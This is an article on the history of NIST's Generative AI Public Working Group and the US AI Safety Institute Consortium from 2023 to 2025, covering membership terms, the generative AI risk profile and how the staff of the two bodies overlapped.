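# The NIST Generative AI Public Working Group and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium

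## An open group of volunteers, June to October 2023

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened the Generative AI Public Working Group in June 2023. It was a group of volunteers who would help NIST write guidance on the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images, code, video or music. People joined by filling in a web form. The US AI Safety Institute Consortium is a group of organisations that work with NIST on AI and join by signing a research agreement with it. The Commerce Department named the consortium's first members in February 2024, eight months after the working group opened, and NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. The consortium took up many of the working group's subjects, but it is less clear how much of its staff and assignments came from the volunteers.

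### NIST, its framework and its profiles

NIST is part of the Commerce Department and, as Reuters noted in *US to launch working group on generative AI, address its risks* (2023), is not a regulator. Elham Tabassi, its chief AI adviser, said in Washington AI Network's *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi* (2024), a podcast episode recorded that May, that NIST develops guidelines, runs evaluations and works on the science of measurement, but does not certify anything. She gave the example of face recognition algorithms, which failed in NIST's first series of tests whenever a person was not looking straight into the camera. She argued that measuring such failures gives developers something definite to go back and fix.

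In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which is voluntary and has four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets policies and decides who is responsible for what. Under "map", it works out where a system will operate and what could go wrong there. Under "measure", it tests and tracks those risks, and under "manage", it chooses which of them to act on and then acts. Each function has categories and subcategories, most of which briefly state a result the organisation should be able to show. Govern 1.1, for instance, is that the organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that apply to its AI.

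In this scheme, risk combines how likely an event is with how large its consequences would be. Tabassi pointed out that consequences can be good as well as bad, so the assessment should also include the risk of not using a technology.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), which drew on the volunteers' work, defines a profile as the AI RMF adapted to one setting, application or technology. NIST made this profile "cross-sectoral", meaning that it covers risks common to many industries, because a hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same language model.

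Under Govern 1.6, for example, an organisation should keep an inventory of its AI systems. An unsigned draft table of generative AI guidance, which Bich-Thuy Le annotated and sent to NIST as a public comment, describes how generative AI makes this harder. A company may not know what data went into a model, and may not notice that ordinary office software contains one. The drafters therefore suggested that each inventory entry record the underlying model and its version, the restrictions on its use, and the date of the last risk assessment.

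### Setting up the group

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while NIST was still finishing the AI RMF. By Tabassi's account, NIST staff began interviewing outside experts soon after the framework was published, asking whether it already needed changing. The experts said it was still valid, but that NIST had to learn about the risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST formed the public working group to study those risks.

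Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the working group on 22 June 2023, a few days after President Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco. NIST asked for volunteers with technical expertise from the private and public sectors and gave them until 9 July to fill in an online form. The group would meet in a shared online workspace. NIST said in its emailed invitation that participants could choose whether to help develop the profile, the group's main product.

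Tabassi said that any individual could sign up, except certain people from certain countries, whom government security rules excluded. She did not mention any test of expertise. The law firm Wiley told its clients in *NIST Announces Generative AI Working Group* (2023) that membership could be an important opportunity to shape future guidance.

NIST gave the group three goals. In the short term, it would gather input for a generative AI profile of the AI RMF. In the midterm, it would support NIST's work on testing and measurement, including NIST's part in the AI Village at the 2023 DEF CON, a large annual conference of computer security specialists and hackers. In the longer term, it would look for ways to use powerful generative AI on problems in health, the environment and climate change. The profile is the goal most clearly traceable to a published result. Neither the finished profile nor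 Tabassi's account of the group mentions any work on health or climate.

### Four subjects

In the introduction to the profile, published in July 2024, NIST wrote that the group's focus "was limited to" governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. The June 2023 announcement contains no such list, and it is not clear who drew it up. The wording in the introduction suggests that staff set the limit, but in Appendix A, which describes each subject, NIST wrote that the four were themes "derived" from the consultation. Both could be true if staff narrowed the field after an early round of discussion. The choice mattered because NIST's suggested actions in the profile mainly address these four subjects.

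Governance covers an organisation's own rules on which uses of generative AI it allows, who reviews the output and what records it keeps. For example, a company might put a chatbot in a higher internal risk tier than its older software. Before buying a model, it might also ask the supplier for a list of the model's software components.

Content provenance means tracing where a piece of content came from and what has happened to it since. A developer can attach metadata recording who made an image and when, or embed a watermark that software can detect later. Tabassi said provenance data can give people some information about a picture's origin and history but does not by itself make the picture trustworthy. She also said the wider problem of misinformation was outside NIST's work.

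Pre-deployment testing means finding out what a system does before the public gets it. NIST warned in Appendix A that a good score on a professional licensing exam written for humans does not guarantee that a model is reliable in that profession, and that results from a laboratory benchmark may not carry over to real use. It suggested supplementing the testing methods of the time with structured feedback from people outside the development team, gathered through focus groups, field trials, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

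For incident disclosure, NIST borrowed a broad definition of an incident that includes injury to health, including psychological harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property or the environment. No formal channel for reporting such events existed when NIST wrote the appendix. Several public databases collected them under their own ad hoc rules, some of which relied on the amount of press coverage. In practice, disclosure involves an organisation keeping logs, deciding in advance who reports an incident, and sharing what it learns with others who run similar systems.

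### Who took part, and who held the pen

The usual figure for the group's size, "more than 2,500 members", comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's April 2024 announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order on AI*. It is best read as a count of people who had signed up, because people joined by filling out a form and work on the profile was optional. The department didn't say how many members wrote or edited anything, and the number of active drafters may have been far smaller.

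First-hand accounts of the work are scarce. Dennis McDonald, a consultant, posted the note he had used to introduce himself to the other volunteers in *My Interest in the "NIST Generative AI Public Working Group (NIST GAI-PWG)"*. He argued that generative AI can change how organisations make decisions and who makes them, so ways of measuring risk may have to change too. He did not describe how the group turned such views into text.

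Two company executives, Huang and Bousaidi, sent NIST a public comment that mentions the working group only as a past collaborator of Huang's firm on generative AI security. NIST's list of public comments includes the group among the senders, but the submission was not a statement by the volunteers.

NIST staff led the group. In Appendix A, NIST thanked nine of them by name as leads, including Reva Schwartz, Martin Stanley and Harold Booth. The profile's publication record lists Autio, Schwartz and six others as authors, all of whom NIST described as staff and guest researchers. Only Schwartz and Stanley are on both lists. NIST thanked the volunteers as a group for their comments and contributions.

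Le's annotated table may show part of the drafting between the summer of 2023 and the publication of the profile. It is certainly an earlier version of the finished text, since 20 of the 24 items in its list of governance controls reappear word for word in Appendix A. One suggested action concerns reporting powerful models under the Defense Production Act, a duty that President Biden created on 30 October 2023, so this version probably dates from after that day. NIST logged Le's comment on 2 February 2024, almost three months before the first public draft of the profile. Le could plausibly have found the table in the group's online workspace, but this is a guess, because neither the table nor the notes mention the group.

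The notes show what a contribution could look like. Le proposed extra items and rewordings, and warned that more frequent audits could overload an organisation and lead to bad audits. Le also wanted data lineage (the record of how data moves and changes) treated separately from data provenance. In the published list of controls, NIST kept provenance but did not add lineage. No public document shows who made that choice or why, but the staff leadership and the author list both suggest that NIST employees and guest researchers made the final decisions and the volunteers advised them.

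### The executive order

The group worked through the summer of 2023 without a public deadline for the profile. On 30 October, President Biden (2023) issued *Executive Order 14110*, which gave the Commerce Department a list of tasks to carry out through NIST. Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) called for "a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework" for generative AI, which was in substance the profile the volunteers had been helping with since the summer. It was due within 270 days, by 26 July 2024.

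The order assigned the guidance to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director and in coordination with the Secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security. Section 4.1 does not mention the working group. The order required NIST to deliver the guidance by a fixed date, but the AI RMF and any profile of it remained voluntary for companies. The same deadline applied to several other tasks in section 4.1, including guidance on secure software development for generative AI and guidelines for red-teaming. Tabassi said that the order gave the existing work "more urgency and speed".

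NIST wrote on its website, in *Develop a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework*, that the volunteers' work on a profile "supports fulfilling" the new assignment. In *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*, it also linked the group to a second task, a report on labelling and detecting synthetic content under section 4.5(a) of the order. That report overlapped with the group's work on content provenance.

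The volunteers also stopped being the main channel for outside advice on the profile. On 21 December 2023 NIST published a request for information in the Federal Register (2023). Anyone could respond, and NIST encouraged respondents to consider the working group's activities. NIST planned to combine the replies with the group's work in its own draft, then release that draft for public comment.

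## From open sign-up to signed agreements, November 2023 to February 2024

While the volunteers were still helping with the profile, NIST began recruiting for a second body. This time it wanted organisations rather than individuals, and asked them to sign a contract.

### How the institute and the consortium began

Published accounts disagree about when this process began. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, while Secretary Raimondo was at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. The Department of Commerce (2023) wrote that the institute, led by NIST, would help develop standards for testing AI models and give researchers places to test them. Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* reported that Raimondo told the summit audience the same day that she would "almost certainly be calling on many of you" to join a consortium.

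NIST opened the consortium on 2 November with a Federal Register notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), which invited organisations to send letters of interest. On 7 February 2024, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer. She announced the consortium's first members the next day.

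The government itself caused some of the confusion about when the consortium began. In its February release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, the Department of Commerce wrote that Raimondo had announced the "creation" of the consortium, although NIST had been recruiting since November. The news site VentureBeat, in *White House touts new AI safety consortium*, dated the announcement to 31 October 2023. The notice of 2 November is the better starting point, because NIST used it to establish the consortium and set the terms of entry.

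In the notice, NIST gave the consortium nine tasks, including benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, methods for red-teaming, tools for authenticating digital content, and guidance on the skills that AI workers need. In a press release the same day, NIST (2023) called the institute and consortium "central" to its assignments under Executive Order 14110. Its first example of these assignments was the generative AI profile, so NIST connected the consortium to the working group's main product from the start, at least on paper.

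### The workshop of 17 November

NIST held a half-day workshop for prospective members on 17 November 2023, at the Commerce Department in Washington and online. According to the agenda for NIST's *A USAISI Workshop* (2023), the panelists were Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, Ali Farhadi of the Allen Institute for AI, and Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University. All three organisations were later among the consortium's first members. After the panel, NIST staff asked the audience what working groups the consortium should have and what resources it would need.

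Jake Taylor, NIST's senior adviser for critical and emerging technologies, gave mostly practical reasons on a slide headed "Why a consortium?" in NIST's deck *A USAISI Workshop*. Public bodies, companies and foreign partners needed a shared space for complex conversations and joint research. There they could agree on how to evaluate capabilities and run red-teaming exercises, set up test environments, and prepare for formal standards.

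Another slide divided the institute's work into research, implementation and the consortium. NIST listed working groups, shared guidance and draft standards under the consortium. The volunteers' main job had been to help with a risk management profile, but NIST put such profiles under implementation.

The most direct link between the two bodies is the line "Driven from experiences with the Generative AI Public Working Group" on the slide about the consortium's approach. The slide also covered the research agreement, the use of working groups and the call for letters of interest. It is unclear which of these the line refers to, and NIST did not list the experiences. The line is good evidence that staff had the volunteers in mind when they designed the consortium, but it does not show that NIST moved people or unfinished work from the working group to the consortium.

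The consortium also had precedents in biotechnology. Taylor's slides listed four NIST consortia in that field, including Genome in a Bottle, which produces carefully characterised human genomes that laboratories can use as benchmarks. NIST used these groups for "pre-competitive" problems, which rival companies share and can work on together before they compete over products. In a presentation, NIST (2020) listed access to both small and large companies as an advantage of consortia, and the continuing work of managing agreements and funding as a difficulty. NIST was therefore already familiar with consortia when volunteers began working on generative AI, and the signed agreement probably comes more from that experience than from the working group.

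Kamie Roberts, who managed NIST's work on the executive order, and Reva Schwartz, one of the volunteers' NIST leads, proposed four consortium working groups:

- Generative AI, covering its risks and capabilities.
- Synthetic content, covering authentication, detection, labelling and deepfakes.
- Evaluating AI capabilities, covering red-teaming, other testing before release, and monitoring after it.
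- Society and technology, covering standards and putting the AI RMF into practice.

The agreement that NIST drew up in December had five working groups. The law firm Husch Blackwell listed them as risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. NIST had separated red-teaming from other evaluations, added the group on safety and security, and dropped the one on society and technology.

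Husch Blackwell wrote that NIST based the five groups on the workshop. That is plausible, since NIST had asked for feedback there, but it is unclear whether participants wanted these particular changes. In the November notice, NIST had promised to study how people make sense of AI in different settings, but none of the five groups had this as its named subject. Neither the notice nor the new list had a group for incident disclosure, one of the volunteers' four subjects. Content provenance carried over most clearly, into the group on synthetic content.

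### What members agreed to

A Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA) is a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner, under a law intended to help move research out of government laboratories. NIST told the workshop that "everyone signs the same one", so a small charity would have the same terms as Google, and NIST would not have to negotiate hundreds of separate contracts. NIST could make a different arrangement with organizations that the law did not allow to sign a CRADA.

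The December 2023 template set an annual fee of $1,000. With 200 members, that would raise about $200,000 a year, very little for a national research programme. VentureBeat reported that a bipartisan group of senators had asked for $10 million to help set up the institute, but that the request's status was unclear. Rumman Chowdhury, a former head of Twitter's machine learning ethics team, told VentureBeat that the executive order had given the institute "an unfunded mandate". The fee was too small to solve that problem, and its main effect was probably to make organisations decide whether membership was worth paying for.

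Each member had to name a project team, so that NIST knew who would take part and whose work the agreement covered. Colleagues outside the team could not simply turn up at meetings. Under the template, each member was also expected to work in at least one consortium working group.

Members could influence the direction of the work through steering committees, but NIST's consortium manager had the final authority. Neither companies nor civil society groups could outvote NIST, so companies could not use their numbers to push through guidance on their own products. The public working group was much the same in this respect.

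The publication terms were a bigger change. Members could not disclose the results of consortium work until they were published jointly. For instance, if a university team and a software company found a serious flaw in a common safety test, the university could not immediately post the result on its own. The template also provided for a 30-day review. Such a review gives partners time to correct mistakes and check whether a draft reveals anything they shared in confidence.

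Once published, the results would be in the public domain, so anyone could use them and no member could own them. A company that helped devise a new chatbot test in the consortium could use the test but could not charge its rivals for it. These terms are unusually generous for a CRADA. NIST tells partners in its general description of these agreements that they may own what their employees invent, and that NIST may protect project information for up to five years.

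At the workshop, NIST had pointed prospective members to a sample agreement from its cybersecurity centre. In a CRADA text from that centre, NIST and its partners agree to put their inventions in the public domain and not to exchange any proprietary information. The ban on exchanging proprietary information would have been awkward for the AI consortium, because NIST wanted members to contribute models and data. The December template instead allowed members to share proprietary information and protected it. This protection began only with the agreement, and NIST had warned applicants in the November notice that it would not treat anything in their letters of interest as proprietary.

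The term ran to January 2029, five years after the consortium began work, so NIST was clearly planning well beyond the July 2024 deadline for the profile.

### The first members

NIST initially asked for letters of interest by 2 December 2023 but accepted them until mid-January 2024. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) reports that it received over 600. The page misprints the start of the submission period, 2 November 2023, as 2 November 2024, and gives the end as 15 January 2024.

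On 8 February, NIST announced more than 200 members. The other 400 or so applicants could still join because they had already sent a letter, and some may have needed more time for their lawyers to approve a contract. NIST had said it would choose among complete letters on a first come, first served basis. This was simple, but it favoured organisations already following NIST's announcements and able to reply quickly.

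The NIST membership list included most of the large American AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It also included banks, hospitals, universities, defence contractors and the New York Public Library. State technology departments from California and Kansas were on the list, so Husch Blackwell was mistaken when it complained that there were no state governments. NIST marked five members as provisional, including Stability AI and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. Humane Intelligence appeared twice, so the number of entries is slightly higher than the number of organisations.

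Many small organisations also joined despite the fee and the contract, including Queer in AI, LA Tech4Good and Erika Britt Consulting. The list does not show how many others looked at the terms and decided not to apply.

### Joining as a person and joining as an organisation

| | Public working group (June 2023) | Consortium (template of December 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Individual volunteers, apart from some whom government security rules excluded | Organisations that can contribute expertise, products, data or models |
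| Cost | No fee announced | $1,000 a year |
| Legal tie | An online form | A CRADA, or another agreement for bodies that cannot sign one |
| Confidentiality | No research contract restricting what volunteers could publish | No disclosure of results before joint publication; protection for proprietary information |
| Who decides | NIST staff | Steering committees have a role, but NIST's consortium manager has final authority |
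| How the public sees the work | Drafts and a final text published by NIST | Joint publications, which go into the public domain |

In June 2023, an independent researcher who tests whether chatbots reveal personal information could join the working group as a volunteer by filling in NIST's form, as the consultant Dennis McDonald did.

In November she would have had trouble with the letter of interest because she had the expertise but no organisation. NIST asked for the organisation's address and contact person, the role it would play, its expertise, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. The notice was addressed to organisations throughout, and NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, explicitly stated that individuals could not join in a personal capacity.

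She had some ways around this. She could set up a company, and the list included Erika Britt Consulting, which suggests that NIST did not insist on large ones. She could also take part through an existing member such as LF AI & Data, an open-source foundation within the Linux Foundation. White, Malaika and colleagues wrote on LF AI & Data's website that people from its generative AI community had joined all five consortium working groups. To join them, she would need a place on the foundation's project team and would have to follow its agreement with NIST. Otherwise she could send NIST public comments like anyone else, but would not be there when members discussed the work.

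### Openness and confidentiality

NIST repeatedly promised that the consortium would be "open and transparent", and used almost the same words for the public working group. In one set of prepared remarks for the November workshop, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute (USAISI) Workshop on Collaboration*, the speaker went further, arguing that no single company or research group had the answer to AI safety. The speaker said "the solution cannot be secret", because people would trust AI only if knowledge about its safety was open. In the slides, Taylor promised an open approach only "where possible".

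The agreement matches the slides more closely than the speech. There was a practical reason for this, although NIST emphasized collaboration more than confidentiality in its public statements. Volunteers can offer opinions about how to test a language model without revealing anything valuable, but a company takes a commercial risk when it lets others examine an unreleased model or the data from its failed tests. If a competitor could publish what it saw, the company would probably keep the model to itself. The agreement made it easier for NIST to ask for models and data as well as advice.

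Members who spoke publicly at the launch were enthusiastic about the shared work and did not discuss the terms. In AIwire's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute and 200-Member Consortium* (2024), Shea Brown, the head of the auditing firm BABL AI, welcomed the plan to develop a science of measuring AI systems. Lena Smart of the database company MongoDB said her company would help organisations test AI safely without stifling innovation. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said at the press briefing that the agency had long experience of bringing such groups together and making sure "all voices are heard".

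Outsiders, however, had to wait for the finished product, and putting results in the public domain does not reveal which proposals members rejected or who argued against them. If a project never led to a joint publication, the public might learn nothing from it. This matters particularly in safety testing, where a test that did not work can be as useful to other researchers as one that did.

Outsiders cannot follow the discussions of either the volunteers or the consortium, so the two groups differ less than they may seem to. The biggest changes were in who could take part and what participants could publish on their own afterwards.

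Some lawmakers were already worried about openness at the institute. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties wrote to NIST about its planned research grants. According to VentureBeat, citing Politico, they criticised a lack of transparency and the absence of an announced competition for the money. The letter concerned grants rather than the consortium's agreement, so it is only indirect evidence about the consortium.

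Academics and civil society groups met the AI Safety Institute's staff in September 2024. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), they wanted clearer information about the AI Safety Institute's goals and more attention to smaller companies and organisations. They also recommended the kind of public participation that NIST had used to write the AI RMF. Their comments concerned the AI Safety Institute as a whole and did not single out the CRADA. Seven of the 15 organisations at the meeting were on the consortium's first membership list, so the criticism did not come only from organisations that had failed to join.

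For small organisations, the $1,000 was probably less of a burden than the staff time. A large company can assign several people to different consortium working groups and have a lawyer read the contract, while a charity with four employees may struggle to spare one person for one group. The entry dates were another obstacle, because NIST stopped taking letters after about ten weeks and still described the consortium as closed to new members in December 2024. The public working group's sign-up period had lasted only 17 days.

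## Who did what in 2024: the profile, the consortium and the institute

At the start of 2024, two groups had the generative AI profile among their tasks. Volunteers in the public working group were already helping with it. The consortium's research agreement also assigned Consortium Working Group 1 to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, nearly the same wording the executive order used for the profile.

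The consortium had little time to write anything, because the first public draft of the profile came out on 29 April, less than 12 weeks after NIST announced the first members. When NIST described its plan to combine the volunteers' work with the replies to its request for information, it did not mention the consortium.

A slide from June 2024 may explain the double assignment. Tabassi (2024) wrote in *AI Innovation Lab* that the consortium working groups "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the executive order. That description better suits a group that helps organisations use an existing text than one that writes the first version. NIST may have intended this role from the start, although the group's formal task was to develop the companion.

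### From the April draft to the final profile

Published accounts differ on how many risks the April draft covered. The U.S. Department of Commerce counted 13, while the law firm Hogan Lovells gave 12 in *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance*. Miller (2024) wrote in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* that there were ten, but two items in the article's list each combine two risks, so the list also comes to 12. The department's 13 is probably a mistake.

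The department and Hogan Lovells both reported that the draft had more than 400 suggested actions. The final version of July 2024 still had 12 risks but "just over 200" actions, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. NIST therefore removed or merged about half of the actions in three months. It did not explain the cut in the July announcement.

Each action in the final profile has a code that ties it to a subcategory of the AI RMF, and a list of the risks it addresses. Manage 4.3, for example, covers communicating and tracking incidents. One of its actions, MG-4.3-002, is to keep procedures for recording errors, near-misses and negative impacts. NIST linked this action to "confabulation", its word for a model confidently producing false content, and to information integrity more broadly. A company worried about a chatbot's false answers can look up that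 risk and find the actions that address it.

The risks changed less than the actions. The draft grouped toxicity with bias and homogenization (many systems producing the same outputs or errors). The final version drops "toxicity" from that category's name and groups hateful content with dangerous and violent content. NIST also widened the heading on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "information" to "information or capabilities".

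NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was already some evidence, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. It cited studies that found the language models of the time gave little more help with biological weapons than an ordinary search engine. It added that specialised biological design tools might help more, and that the risk needed continued monitoring.

NIST took public comments for about five weeks between the two versions, ending on 2 June. Its list of comments on the profile has about 80 entries, most of them dated the last day. Around a dozen came from individuals writing in their own names, so people who could not join the consortium still had a way to respond to the text. NIST (2024) said in the Federal Register that it would not accept comments with a request for confidentiality, whereas consortium members could share proprietary information under protection.

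OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Queer in AI, all consortium members, also sent NIST public comments on the draft profile, separate from anything they may have said about it inside the consortium.

NIST's editorial review board approved the profile on 25 July, and NIST published it the next day, the deadline set by the executive order.

### Whom NIST credited

In the profile's acknowledgments, NIST thanked "the community, including the NIST Generative AI Public Working Group", along with eight staff members and guest researchers. The profile mentions the consortium only in a general description of NIST's work on AI, as a body NIST established to continue the efforts begun by the executive order. The contact address belongs to the AI Innovation Lab, part of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, rather than to the AI Safety Institute.

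This is good evidence that NIST regarded the volunteers as contributors to the profile, but much weaker evidence that the consortium contributed nothing. The word "including" allows for other contributors, and five of the eight authors also belonged to the NIST team for the consortium, so they could have picked up members' ideas without crediting them.

NIST also left contributors out of other documents. In its May 2024 notice asking for comments, it wrote that the replies to the request for information had informed the draft, but it did not mention the volunteers, who had certainly contributed. It mentioned neither the volunteers nor the consortium in the July announcement.

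The volunteers may have done more than the final acknowledgments suggest. Miller wrote that the public working group had identified the draft's risk categories, but NIST did not say in the final profile who had come up with the list of risks. Miller's article is a journalist's summary of a long draft, so it is not conclusive, but a large group of volunteers could plausibly have supplied such a list.

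### Where the four subjects went

The table below is an interpretation of how the volunteers' subjects related to the five consortium working groups, based on their names and descriptions. NIST did not publish a table showing this.

| Volunteers' subject | Closest consortium working group | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Group 1, risk management for generative AI | Close, since both are about how an organisation manages risk |
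| Content provenance | Group 2, synthetic content | Close, since both include authentication and labelling |
| Pre-deployment testing | Group 3, capability evaluations, and Group 4, red-teaming | One subject became two groups |
| Incident disclosure | None | Perhaps part of Group 1's work |
| None | Group 5, safety and security | Largely new as a separate subject |

The split in testing makes sense given how NIST described red-teaming in the profile. A capability evaluation can be a fixed set of questions that anyone can run again, while red-teaming depends heavily on who does it. NIST distinguished exercises by the general public, by experts, by a mixture of the two, and by people working with a generative AI system. It suggested, for instance, that experts could check or rewrite prompts written by members of the public. Working out which kind of team finds which kind of flaw could easily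 be enough work for a separate group.

NIST's final profile still covers incident disclosure, with actions on reviewing incidents after they happen and reporting them where the law requires, as with breaches of health data or crashes of self-driving vehicles. A formal reporting channel was missing, however. Building one would have required companies to cooperate, which a consortium is well suited to arrange, so it is surprising that the consortium had no group for it.

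### The people in both bodies

The staff lists give firmer evidence of continuity than the subjects do. NIST named nine public working group leads and eight profile authors, 15 people in all because Schwartz and Stanley were both. Nine of those 15 also appear on the NIST project team in the consortium's agreement.

| | On the consortium's NIST team | Not on it |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the profile | Dunietz, Roberts, Tabassi | Autio, Hall, Jain |
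| Lead of the public working group | Awad, Lee, Przybocki, Yee | Belli, Booth, Heyman |
| Both | Schwartz, Stanley | |

The five authors on the consortium team had central jobs in NIST's AI work. Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer, and Kamie Roberts managed the work on the executive order. Schwartz, a research scientist, led NIST's work on bias in AI. According to NIST's *Speaker Biographies* (2024), prepared for a symposium that September, Jesse Dunietz handled international engagement and standards for the AI Innovation Lab, and Stanley led the lab's work to get organisations to use the AI RMF.

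The three other authors had looser ties to NIST. Chloe Autio ran her own consulting practice and worked with NIST as an associate. NIST's publication database has "(Ctr)" after her name, which presumably means contractor. Tabassi's slides from June 2024 list Patrick Hall as an associate and Shomik Jain as "pathway", a label they also use for a student. Both were on a team in the AI Innovation Lab that Schwartz led. They may have been absent from the consortium team only because of the kind of appointment they had.

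Autio had another link to the consortium through her seat on the board of Humane Intelligence, one of its first members. This shows how small the circle of people working on these questions was, but not that she took part in consortium work.

The overlap in staff does not prove that NIST meant the consortium to succeed the working group, because an agency with few specialists in generative AI would probably have put many of the same people on both projects. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Miller that NIST was "notoriously underfunded, understaffed". The lists also do not show how much time anyone gave to either project.

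Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for the volunteers, because NIST does not appear to have published their names and the consortium's public list covers organisations rather than individuals. NIST could in principle check the volunteers' sign-up forms against members' project teams.

The public evidence, including statements from members, does not support even a rough estimate of how many people took part in both the working group and the consortium, though given the size of the two bodies, it would be surprising if nobody did. White and colleagues did not mention the earlier volunteer group in their post about LF AI & Data's part in the consortium, although some of the foundation's people may have belonged to it. The comments on the draft profile do not help either, since anyone could send one without having been a volunteer.

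### Public drafts, joint research and model testing

The profile was one of five products that NIST released on 26 July 2024, though it had developed them in different ways. Three were final versions of drafts from April: the profile, the plan for international engagement on standards, and the guide to secure software development, which deals with problems such as malicious training data. The profile and the plan drew on replies to the request for information. NIST had used an online workshop in January for the guide. A fourth April draft, on synthetic content, was not among the July releases.

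The fourth product in July was Dioptra, free software for testing how attacks affect an AI model. For example, if someone tampers with training data so that a model mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs, Dioptra can help measure how much worse the model performs. NIST presented it as a response to the part of the executive order on model testing.

The fifth, from the AI Safety Institute, was the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). A foundation model is a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" means that people can use it for good or for harm. The draft offered developers seven approaches to preventing deliberate misuse, such as using a model to get help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to create sexual images of people without their consent. It was voluntary, like the profile, and open for public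 comment until 9 September.

The profile and AI 800-1 both cover weapons and abusive images, but they are for different readers. A hospital that wants to buy a chatbot could use the profile to decide what to ask the supplier and how to monitor the answers. AI 800-1 was for the company that builds the underlying model and must decide whether it is safe to release. This difference matches the split within NIST in 2024. In the June slides, Tabassi presented the AI Innovation Lab, with the AI RMF at its centre, and Elizabeth Kelly presented the institute, whose plans began with testing the most advanced models directly. Both included the consortium in their part of the presentation.

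The institute did not do this testing through the consortium, whose agreement excluded national security testing of specific models. The agreement's other terms make the reason fairly clear. Members, many of them competitors, had to publish results jointly and put them in the public domain. If NIST found that an unreleased model could help someone make a nerve agent, it could not reasonably share the details with hundreds of organisations, including the developer's rivals, and then publish them.

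The clause still allowed members to work on methods. OpenAI, for example, could help other members design a test of whether chatbots give useful advice on making pathogens. The government would need a separate arrangement with OpenAI to apply such a test to the company's next model.

In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, whose title uses the institute's later name. Both companies were also consortium members, so each had two relationships with NIST. In November the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce to test AI for national security risks. Its members were government experts from bodies including the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency.

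This work was very different from a consortium meeting. In May 2026 NIST wrote that developers often gave the institute models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that its newer agreements allowed testing in classified environments. These details may not all apply to the first agreements of 2024, but the institute had to handle dangerous capabilities and trade secrets from the start.

### What the consortium had produced by December

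The consortium, which by then had more than 290 members, met in person for the first time in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* reported that the consortium worked with both the AI Safety Institute and the AI Innovation Lab, and described three pieces of work that members had presented.

One was a voluntary reporting template for the generative AI profile, meant to help organisations share data and analysis about how they manage risk. This is the clearest case of the consortium taking up something the volunteers had helped to make. It also fits Tabassi's description of the consortium working groups as implementing parts of the executive order. The template resembles incident disclosure but differs from it because a company can report how it manages risk without revealing that anything has gone wrong.

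Another presentation covered how to test whether foundation models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Members looked at how to assess a model's capabilities, describe a realistic threat and design the evaluation. These steps depend on one another because a test needs a clear account of what an attacker lacks. A model that answers difficult biology questions correctly may add little danger if the hardest part of making a weapon is the laboratory work. NIST later referred to a chemical and biological security task group in the original consortium. None of the five numbered groups had that name, so members must have organised some of the work in smaller or additional groups.

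The third presentation covered safeguards for models that companies offer as a service, which users access through the company's systems without having a copy. Members had assessed the difficulties of preventing deliberate misuse and what to do next. This seems closest to Group 5's work.

These public results were modest for ten months of work. NIST described them as findings, assessments and possible paths, and did not announce a finished standard or test. The consortium may have had more under way, since its terms kept results private until joint publication. Its hundreds of initial members also had to sign agreements and name their teams before they could do much together. Still, by the end of 2024 the volunteers' work had led to a final NIST publication, and the consortium's best-documented project on generative AI risk management was a tool for using that publication.

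### Did the public working group end?

NIST does not appear to have announced that it was closing the public working group. In the final profile, NIST wrote that the group "was an open, transparent, and collaborative process". The past tense suggests that the group's main work was over by July 2024, but it could refer only to the consultation on the profile. NIST's original announcement, which describes the group's longer-term plans, is still online.

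The group most likely stopped because NIST had the material it needed. NIST promised in the profile that future revisions would cover more risks and actions, but it did not say whether it would ask the volunteers to help again.

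## The consortium under new names, 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. NIST had published the profile six months earlier, so this mainly affected later work. The revocation ended NIST's assignments under the order and removed one of the main reasons for the consortium. NIST had written in the 2023 notice that many of the problems members would work on came from the order.

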